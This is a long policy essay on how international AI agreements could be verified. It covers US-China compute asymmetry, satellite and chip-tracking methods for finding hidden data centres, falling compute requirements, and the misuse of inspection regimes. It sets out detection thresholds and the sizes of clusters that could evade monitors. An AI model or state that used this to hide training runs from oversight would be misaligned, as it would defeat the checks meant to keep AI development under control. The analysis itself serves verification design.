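Anthropic redacted much of METR's October 2026 assessment because it feared helping other developers. The fear is reasonable, since those developers could use a detailed account of how AI speeds up research to speed up their own. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so that readers know where the gaps are. This is considerably better than leaving evidence out without saying so. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret it. Other experts might have helped, but they cannot see the redacted evidence.

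Laboratories have a stronger case for keeping research methods secret than for withholding most test results and incidents. A competitor gains little commercially from learning that a model revealed a hidden password, but far more from learning how Anthropic divides work between people and AI. Laboratories could therefore share most test results and incidents directly, and have an evaluator examine questions about research methods and report only a conclusion.

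### Competition law

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and a promise by the leading laboratories to delay their next models could look like one. The delay might make everyone safer, but it would also protect the laboratories' income from existing models. In their own proposal, Altman and Brockman praise competition for driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

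In a cautionary case from the car industry, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had held back a technology that would have benefited the public, whereas AI laboratories would be holding back one they consider dangerous. A regulator would still have to decide whether the danger was real or an excuse.

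The Commission accepted some of the car makers' technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By the same logic, AI companies should face much less legal risk from sharing jailbreaks or a common test set than from agreeing on release dates. They can also ask competition authorities for guidance in advance, or ask legislators to impose the limit, so that they would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. The White House accord encourages companies to meet about safety, but it is voluntary and does not change competition law.

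### Fear of copying

Giving competitors access to a model exposes it to distillation, a risk that publishing a figure doesn't carry. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, one. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

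Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of these people is neutral, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of a model's ability came from another model's answers.

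The copying accusations are a limited argument against cross-testing, because the companies allegedly copied models that were already available to customers, and refusing safety tests would not have stopped them. A safety test also needs far fewer answers than an industrial copying campaign, so the lab being tested could cap the number of questions and limit them to agreed subjects. Unreleased models are a harder case, because a rival can't yet obtain their answers any other way. For these models, an outside evaluator could run the rival's tests and return only the scores.

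The accusations probably do more damage to trust between the two countries. An American company that believes a Chinese competitor has broken its terms of use will be reluctant to give it special access, even for a sensible test.

### What California and New York require

State laws require some developers to disclose information whether or not their competitors do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. Companies may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions.

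New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), its main duties are similar: developers above the same revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

These laws give competitors some information about each other, but they do not create reciprocal transparency. Companies send incident reports to the state, which does not open its own work to them in return. Anyone can read the published frameworks, including smaller or foreign developers that the laws do not cover. Two covered companies will learn similar things about each other, but the laws do not entitle either one to question the other, test its unreleased models or withhold its own report if the other's is evasive.

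California's law also defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law does not require a report on a model trained using fewer, however capable it is.

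## Whether mutual visibility works between unequal parties

California applies the same disclosure rules to every large developer. Equal rules are harder to defend between countries, because their AI industries differ greatly in size. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running tracker by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. According to the asymmetry objection, the United States would gain more than China if the two exchanged identical inspection rights.

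### The argument and its premises

Schneier's example was a citizen facing a police officer. Applied to AI agreements, the argument runs:

1. Disclosure gives the observer power over whoever discloses.
2. Mutual disclosure cancels out only between equals.
3. The parties to an AI agreement are unequal.
4. Mutual disclosure therefore favours the stronger party.

The power an inspector gains from disclosure depends on what it sees. A rival can use a copied training method at once, but it can do little with the knowledge that a data centre passed a check.

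The claim about equals is partly right. Suppose a leaked method halves the operations needed to train a model. If an American method leaks to China, China's 10 units of computing do the work of 20, a gain of 10. If a Chinese method leaks to the United States, the gain is 72, because the United States has 72 units to start with. The same secret is worth about seven times as much to the side with more chips, which is roughly what Schneier's exponent was meant to capture. China may well have such secrets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Chinese researchers incredibly inventive despite having far less computing power, and a country short of chips has a strong reason to look for methods that save them. But the example assumes that both sides have equally good secrets, and the leader also has more to lose if it has more of them.

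The United States and China are unequal, though neither leads in everything. But China can refuse to sign, so unfair inspection terms are more likely to result in no treaty than in one that leaves China at the mercy of the United States.

### American and Chinese computing power

Equal quotas of checks would favour the United States because it has more chips, which makes a training run of a given size easier to hide. Suppose a forbidden run, recorded under a false label, would take up 1% of the chip-hours China records in a year but only about 0.14% of America's. If each side re-ran 300 random segments of the other's work, the United States would have a 95% chance of catching China, while China would have a 34% chance of catching the United States. China would need about 2,150 checks to have a 95% chance.

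China could reasonably reject equal quotas of checks, but the two sides could fix this by basing each country's quota on the size of its chip stock. The choice of what to limit will probably cause more trouble. In *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, the arms-control specialist Tong Zhao says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The "unequal treaties" that China signed in the nineteenth century have left officials wary of any deal that might lock the country into second place. The American think-tank NIPP (2026) worries instead that a general slowdown would help China by giving it time to catch up.

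Both could be right about different agreements. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the sevenfold gap, whereas a common ceiling on training runs would make America's extra chips much less useful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, whose draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, acknowledges that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

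The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent for fixed ratios. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

The stronger side currently seems more reluctant. At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two agreed on "minimum guardrails", but the phrase commits neither to much.

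### A country that sells chips and a country that needs them

The United States also controls much of what China would need to close the gap. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and America's Nvidia to ship 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, that figure could stay around 1% through 2028. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rules Washington tightened in November limit sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and require licences for five more countries.

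Equal inspection would help the supplier more than the buyer, because the supplier could use the results to enforce its export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total computing power. A register with serial numbers would show American officials which chips had been smuggled and perhaps who had sold them. China would therefore have a strong reason to leave those chips off the register, even if it intended to obey every limit on training. Inspectors who found the unregistered chips would then report a breach. This problem could easily block a deal unless the United States first agreed not to act against chips already in China.

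The draft treaty has a partial remedy. Members could generally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial, so China would gain legal access to chips by accepting inspection. But sales of chip-making machines would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so the United States could still stop China from buying the machines to make its own chips. Apart from any fear of backdoors in the chips, many Chinese officials would see this as keeping China in second place, even with a better supply.

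American leverage is limited because China now relies less on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to its chief executive in Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the first half of 2026, Nvidia supplied 34% of the AI chips for Chinese data centres and Huawei supplied 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). This decline matters less for a treaty on frontier models. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) finds that Nvidia still dominates frontier training, which such a treaty would limit.

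China can also withhold supplies. It restricted exports of rare earths after the American tariffs of 2025, and the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Each country can therefore punish the other for a breach, unlike Schneier's citizen, who has no such power over the officer.

### An open society and a closed one

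Anyone can learn a lot about American data centres from company accounts, planning applications and local newspapers. Public information about Chinese data centres is patchier. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, and they left China out of a chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

The Americans would learn more than the Chinese from equal inspection rights, an imbalance Khrushchev complained about in Open Skies. But outsiders can already learn a good deal about some Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Letting inspectors count chips at a site whose size has already been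 estimated would reveal little, so Chinese negotiators would give up much less there than at a military site that nobody has written about.

Some Americans think that openness puts their side at a disadvantage. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid enforcement, whereas other countries enforce their treaties as a matter of law. If the same were true of an AI agreement, American companies that broke a limit could face lawsuits, leaks and hostile reporters, while Chinese companies might face none of these. This is a fair concern about a treaty based on trust, but it also supports inspections, which would matter most in the country where courts and newspapers were least likely to expose a breach. Inspections would not solve the enforcement problem, because China could still ignore a finding against it.

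In this case, equal inspection benefits the open country and hurts the closed one. That imbalance could block a deal, as it did in 1955, unless China gets something else in return, most obviously chips. The United States would then be trading chips for information about Chinese AI development, which may be more realistic than seeking identical terms for both sides.

### Countries without frontier developers

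The gap between the two leaders and everyone else is even wider. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It describes Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in conventional supercomputing, as marginal in AI clusters.

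If every member could inspect every other, countries with few large data centres would benefit. Germany, for example, could inspect dozens of huge American data centres and open only a few small ones in return. The leading powers are therefore unlikely to offer such terms. In the draft treaty, the United States and China govern the agreement at first, and other powerful states may join them later. The treaty keeps the council small so that it can act quickly.

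Other countries would still have to accept the limits. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility, and 16 of them cost only about $500,000 in 2025. A university in Brazil could exceed that limit, and Brazil would have no vote on it.

This gap probably would not stop the United States and China from signing, but it might cause the agreement to fail afterwards. The drafters estimate that if the two paused without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Smaller countries therefore have some bargaining power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an international agency should both carry out inspections and share access to AI and its benefits. According to the paper, an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, which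 would exclude the country that the United States most wants to inspect.

### How unequal parties could get fair terms

In Schneier's second example, a doctor tells a patient to "take off your clothes", and it would make no sense for the patient to reply, "You first, doc." But the patient can check that the doctor has a licence, ask for a second opinion and complain to a medical board. These protect the patient better than being able to examine the doctor would. States could likewise design inspections that give each party whatever it needs to be confident in the other, even if the two don't see the same things.

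One reply to the asymmetry objection is that a pass-or-fail check can show whether a country is complying without revealing how strong it is. A register of chips does this less well, because the number of chips a country has is a large part of its strength in AI.

A better reply is that the weaker party may gain more from seeing what the other is doing. If both countries secretly put 5% of their chips into the same forbidden run, and the American run took a month, the Chinese run would take about seven months. The United States could discover a Chinese breach halfway through and still have time to respond. China might learn of an American breach only when the model was finished, so early warning is worth more to China. This reverses Schneier's equation, because here the value of the information comes from the harm it might prevent.

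Inspectors from a third-party institution could also help. Chennery and colleagues found that inspectors from institutions tended to get access to broader areas, while inspectors from rival states examined particular items more closely. An institution would suit a small country without its own experts, and broad access would help inspectors search a very large stock of chips.

Choosing inspection sites jointly would also protect the weaker party. If the inspecting side picks every site, it can choose the ones most useful for spying, and if the host picks, it can steer inspectors away from a breach. The two sides could instead use the coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues propose for network gateways, so that neither controls the selection.

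All these corrections depend on the stronger party agreeing to them. The weaker party's main protection is its ability to refuse, and a small country with no chips of its own is much less able to refuse than China is.

### Unequal by design

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

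The inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused trouble from the start. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would expose their industrial secrets while their American and Soviet competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspectors, although preventing proliferation did not require it. India called the treaty discriminatory and never joined. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly because they had lost patience with the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

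Even so, about 190 states have joined. Many valued a promise from their neighbours more than equality with the Americans. This is the best evidence that unequal duties don't necessarily prevent a deal. But the treaty was least effective with the countries that most wanted nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and all three built them.

The AI draft treaty uses the same bargain as nuclear agreements, in which a country gets the technology by accepting inspection. It is fairer in one important way, because the two leading powers would have to accept continuous monitoring of their own declared data centres. Some of that fairness could be lost if foreign inspectors get less physical access to more sensitive facilities, with more automated checks instead. The countries with the most military AI would have the most facilities to put in that category, so the treaty would need to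 limit how many each could claim.

### What happened to Brin's citizen

Citizens are almost absent from these plans. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work beside laboratory staff, question them and examine the hardware. Krawec's hardware reports and the whistleblowers in Baker and colleagues' plan would likewise inform only the verifier.

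Brin's supporters could fairly object that this drops the core of his idea. A treaty between Washington and Beijing is more like two police forces agreeing to watch each other's feeds while the residents of both cities still can't see them. It also depends on the two governments always wanting to expose each other. They might prefer to overlook each other's military projects, and neither public would know. Companies and governments may also share an interest in reassuring people. Outsiders know about METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring only because METR could publish its conclusion.

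The case against public access is that states could not agree to inspections on those terms. Every government, including those outside the treaty, can see whatever the public can see. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each state would have to keep its exposure below the maximum that is safe against all its enemies at once, which might leave no room for a deal. Publishing inspection schedules would help cheaters avoid the inspectors, and publishing interviews would identify the people who had talked. Governments also find it easier to correct an embarrassing mistake in private.

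These are good reasons to keep the evidence secret, but not the results. A treaty could require an annual public report of how many inspections took place, which hosts refused access, which facilities had special exemptions and which disputes remained open after a deadline. Publishing this would not help anyone train a model. The IAEA already publishes yearly conclusions about its members while keeping most of the details confidential. Citizens would not see inside the facilities, but they would know whether inspectors had, and could ask their own government why it had turned an inspector away. Schneier's objection still applies in countries without a free press or elections, where citizens could do much less with the answer.

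Some citizens already monitor data centres without a treaty. Epoch AI, a private research group, relied partly on satellite images for its estimate for Horinger. An AI treaty that forbade states to hide things from each other's satellites could extend that rule to commercial satellites. The public could then count the large data centres itself, though it would still depend on inspectors to find out what the chips inside were doing.

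## Whether a determined party could hide its AI development

A public count of data centres would miss any site that satellites can't recognise, and a state that meant to cheat would prefer such sites. On the mailing lists of the 1990s, the objection about evasion concerned rich people with private messengers and bug-proof offices. Applied to an AI agreement, it covers three worries: that a party will keep chips or whole sites off the register, that it will lie about the work at a declared site, and that it will make progress with so little computing that the register hardly matters. These worries compound, because every improvement in training methods makes a hidden chip more useful.

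### Sites that nobody has declared

Cooling equipment often reveals a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, measures a site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place beside a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site equivalent to 1,000 has chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 nothing outside the building is distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect satellites to detect data centres reliably only above about 10 megawatts.

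That floor comes from a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the site. But intelligence agencies probably have better tools than one researcher with public images.

Analysts also need some idea of where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search for large data centres that starts with news, satellite images and earlier research, then draws on permits and company disclosures. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the search has located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It does not target smaller sites, and in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that the many centres below 100 megawatts could add up to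 a lot of computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images as an independent check on permits and company publications. In a closed country, analysts would have fewer such documents to check, so they would have to rely more on the images.

Electricity records are another source of evidence, since a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But so does a cryptocurrency mine, and American officials have identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Looking for smaller sites also means checking many more of them. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting a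 site's energy use into a rough number of operations, but warns that this may reveal only large violations. A foreign verifier would also have to get the grid data from the suspect government or steal it.

### Following the chips

Ownership records cover far more chips than photographs do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to their owners, although knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal which building it is in. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million in China. *How to Catch a GPU* supposes that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million too, leaving something like a million untraced, and treats that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

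This limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days at the speed per chip assumed in the earlier examples. They would also draw around 1,000 megawatts, so they would be hard to hide in one place. The paper's more useful conclusion is that if a state actively conceals its sites, a verifier cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

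Smuggling makes the starting count less reliable. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 has a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, a difference large enough to fill thirteen sites of 100,000 each. A smuggled chip may be in a well-known commercial data centre, so it is not necessarily hidden. But the estimate suggests that the United States lost track of hundreds of thousands of chips despite having export controls backed by criminal penalties.

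Wasil and colleagues would look for undeclared chips in customs and financial records. A sudden rise in a region's chip imports beyond what its declared sites could need would be evidence of an undeclared site. An agreement could also require banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Customs data is much less helpful against a country that makes its own chips, so an agreement would need inspectors at the factories.

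Good factory monitoring would make the search for hidden sites easier, because inspectors would have to find only the chips that a party had kept back when the agreement began. *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret factories for frontier chips infeasible at present. The hidden chips would also gradually fail, but better training methods could raise the value of those still working faster than breakdowns reduced their number.

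### Will somebody talk?

Brin expected subordinates to expose their employers' secrets, and money might encourage them to do so. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme that gives people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016, and they later received a total of $83 million.

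The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.5% chance of doing so in any year. Among 287 people, the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4, the chance of at least one report in a year is about 76%. Among 50 people it is 22%. Both figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a project whose managers have chosen everyone for loyalty. An engineer in a police state also risks far more by reporting than a banker in New York, and may have no safe way to collect a reward for it.

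Routine interviews, like the visits Baker and colleagues propose, would give such people a safer chance to talk. But inspectors can only interview people they know about. To find people from a secret laboratory, they might have to start with specialists who had stopped publishing or left a declared company without an obvious new job.

Wasil and colleagues, like Baker and colleagues, would combine several imperfect methods. That seems right for large sites, which leave several kinds of evidence because they need chips, power, cooling and staff. Small sites leave less evidence of every kind, so the methods tend to fail together. *How to Catch a GPU* does not estimate the probability of finding a secret data centre, because that depends on what intelligence agencies can do with all their methods combined, which they don't publish.

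### False reports from declared sites

A verifier can detect hidden AI development much more easily at a site it knows about, because it can return, compare records and question the staff. AI Frontiers argues that if inspectors worked on site, starting an unapproved training run would be about as hard as taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing.

Dean and Larsen are less confident, although their plan is for companies rather than hostile states. Each company would log the chip-hours, user, model and data for each workload, so that auditors could work out what share of its computing went into making models more capable. They argue that the basic log would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to game it. They think extra auditing could keep the error within about 6%, even under that pressure.

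Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If the figure is a share of a company's total computing, a company that reported cutting its capabilities work from 66% to 20% might have cut it only to 26%, which would still be a large reduction. The same 6% matters more if the rule limits the size of individual training runs. At a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Random recomputation could expose a run of that size if the company had labelled it falsely, but not if the company had kept it out of the log.

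Epoch AI warns on its website, which 404 Media quotes, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the arrangements for a particular building are sometimes secret. Anyone checking a limit on one developer would therefore have to trace its work through the records of several companies that rent to it.

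*How to Catch a GPU* treats verifying declared sites as one of the easier problems, because inspectors can have the power cut if they can't resolve a doubt. This is technically reasonable, but switching off a rival's data centre on suspicion would be a serious political step, and the paper doesn't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Progress that needs less and less computing

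The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues for basing verification on compute, first because frontier AI needs a great deal of it. Better training methods undermine that argument. They also make detection harder, because a project that needs fewer chips can fit into a smaller building.

This became more urgent in December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN, that figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models took considerably less. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, had guessed that Claude's Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing, and halved the guess after reading Kaplan's disclosure. An analyst who overestimates how much computing a model needed will also look for secret projects that are too big.

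The post mainly criticizes Plan A, under which developers would publish their improvements in training methods. The plan's rationale is that publication is safe as long as inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to exploit the methods. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, or already are. Another commenter concludes that a pause couldn't last as long as the plan's designers hoped. Nesov is less worried, because the most dangerous abilities may appear only in larger models. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and new methods are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

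### The sixfold estimate

How fast is the requirement falling? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training operations *F* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* is how much extra computing helps and *b* is the quality of the training methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which shared a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

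At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would need for such a run, assuming the same speed per chip as before.

| H100s at the site | Today (10²⁶) | In one year (1.7 × 10²⁵) | In two years (2.8 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | Less than a day |
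| 10,000 | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 16 months | 80 days |

A site of 1,000 H100s is far too small for satellites to recognise reliably. It is nearly useless for a run of this kind today, but in two years it could finish one in under three months. If a treaty kept its ceiling at 10²⁶, declared sites could by then do runs each worth 36 of today's, and inspectors might still report full compliance.

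The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Most of the uncertainty is in *k*, which they could estimate from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The yearly gain is fourfold using LLaMA 2 alone and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1 alone, though they distrust the second result. Scher and Thiergart had used an earlier estimate of about threefold. At that rate, the requirement would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years instead of 2.8 × 10²⁴, which would delay the problem by about a year.

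The calculation may also be too pessimistic about small sites. Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient. If real methods behave like that, the requirement will fall more slowly as it gets lower, and will take longer to reach the level in the bottom row of the table.

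### Lower the ceiling, or limit something else?

An agreement could lower its ceiling on training compute as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to 10²⁴ in about two and a half years to keep that capability out of reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, with a separate ceiling of 10²³ for later training of an existing model. Other proposals start as high as 10²⁷, so their ceilings would have to fall much further.

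A lower ceiling covers more ordinary work. Epoch AI projects that even a fixed threshold will catch a growing number of models as computing gets cheaper, so regulators will have to supervise them all or raise the threshold. Raising it is the opposite of what is needed if the compute required for a given capability is falling. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends thresholds only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and expects regulators to update them and add other measures. This approach would suit a national regulator with the staff to examine models. A treaty that only bans training runs above a threshold would need a similar second stage.

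The parties would also have to decide which operations to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A rule that counted only pretraining could have missed whatever raised the score.

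Another reply is to cap the number of chips instead of the size of a run. Such a cap applies however developers divide their work into runs, and it should slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need chips for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Their model excludes by assumption the case that worries people most, in which AI improves its own software without more chips.

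Some discoveries need very little computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a widely used way to speed up language models, took about 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One chip could do that in 18 days. No plausible cap on chips would have prevented FlashAttention's development, although using the method in a frontier model takes far more computing than inventing it.

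### Checking the research

Inspectors could instead look at research itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, cutting research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute would slow progress to about 58% of its former rate. AI that multiplied research labour by 2.7 would cancel this slowdown, but AIs doing research also run on chips, so a rule that counted their compute would restrain them too. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for growth in research compute, and takes this as support for limiting that compute.

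Someone must define which research counts as making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than let a company relabel harmful work as harmless. They treat activities that use little computing as negligible, which is practical for slowing down a large company but would also leave out low-compute work that leads to advances like FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a model.

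Checks on research work best where outsiders already have access. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could probably tell if the company were running a large undisclosed project, but not whether a government had an undeclared laboratory elsewhere. The draft treaty would ban dangerous research and check for violations in several ways, but its drafters concede that advances in AI or in development methods could weaken the plan.

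### Large enough and early enough

Inspectors need to find a dangerous project in time for somebody to stop it, but they do not have to catch every violation. A few dozen missing chips, for example, would not matter at first. Wasil and colleagues ask that warnings be reliable and arrive before the cheating party has gained a meaningful advantage.

If all the methods together have a 5% chance each month of exposing a particular hidden site, they would expose it during a 289-day training run about 39% of the time. If better training methods shortened the run to eight days, the chance would fall to little more than 1%. But the site must be built and equipped before the run begins. If that took two years and was equally visible, there would be a 71% chance of discovery before the run started. Verifiers should therefore put most of their effort into finding construction and missing chips, since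 building and equipping a site takes time even when training is quick.

Dai observed in 1997 that people in a partly transparent society could still hide things, but with more difficulty. That is some reassurance about most secrets, which aren't worth much trouble to keep. But a state that expected AI to decide its future might accept almost any difficulty or expense. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, a small sum for a great power's defence budget. The state would find it harder to accept the delay, the shortage of people who can be trusted with the secret, and the risk that rivals will discover the project and retaliate.

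Whether the difficulty of hiding a project is enough to protect an agreement depends on what the open developers are doing. If they continue at a controlled pace with a million chips each, a secret project with 10,000 has 1% of the computing power of each and will probably fall behind, so its government gains little by cheating. If everyone else has stopped completely, the same project has no competition and can wait for its methods to improve. A long halt therefore needs much better detection than a slowdown. The difficulty of hiding might protect a halt of a year or two, while hidden clusters remain small, but it would not be safe to assume the same for a decade.

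## Whether the monitoring system could be turned to other uses

To find small hidden sites, a verifier might need customs and bank records, interviews with engineers, devices attached to chips, and inspectors with a right to look in unexpected places. Anyone who had all of these could use them for much more than checking a treaty. The abuse objection consists of four predictions: that inspectors will spy, that the maker of a monitoring device will keep secret access to it, that a government will extend the monitoring beyond treaty compliance to watch its own citizens and firms, and that whoever runs the system will gain lasting power over AI. The evidence is much stronger for some of these predictions than for others.

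### Spies among the inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Lynch (1999) reported in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that American intelligence agencies working under UN cover had tracked Saddam Hussein's movements and listened to the military units that guarded him.

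Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that UNSCOM asked the United States to help it learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The Americans installed equipment in Iraq that intercepted coded radio messages from the security services. They gave UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy the messages that concerned weapons and kept the rest. According to press reports from January 1999, intelligence gathered this way helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

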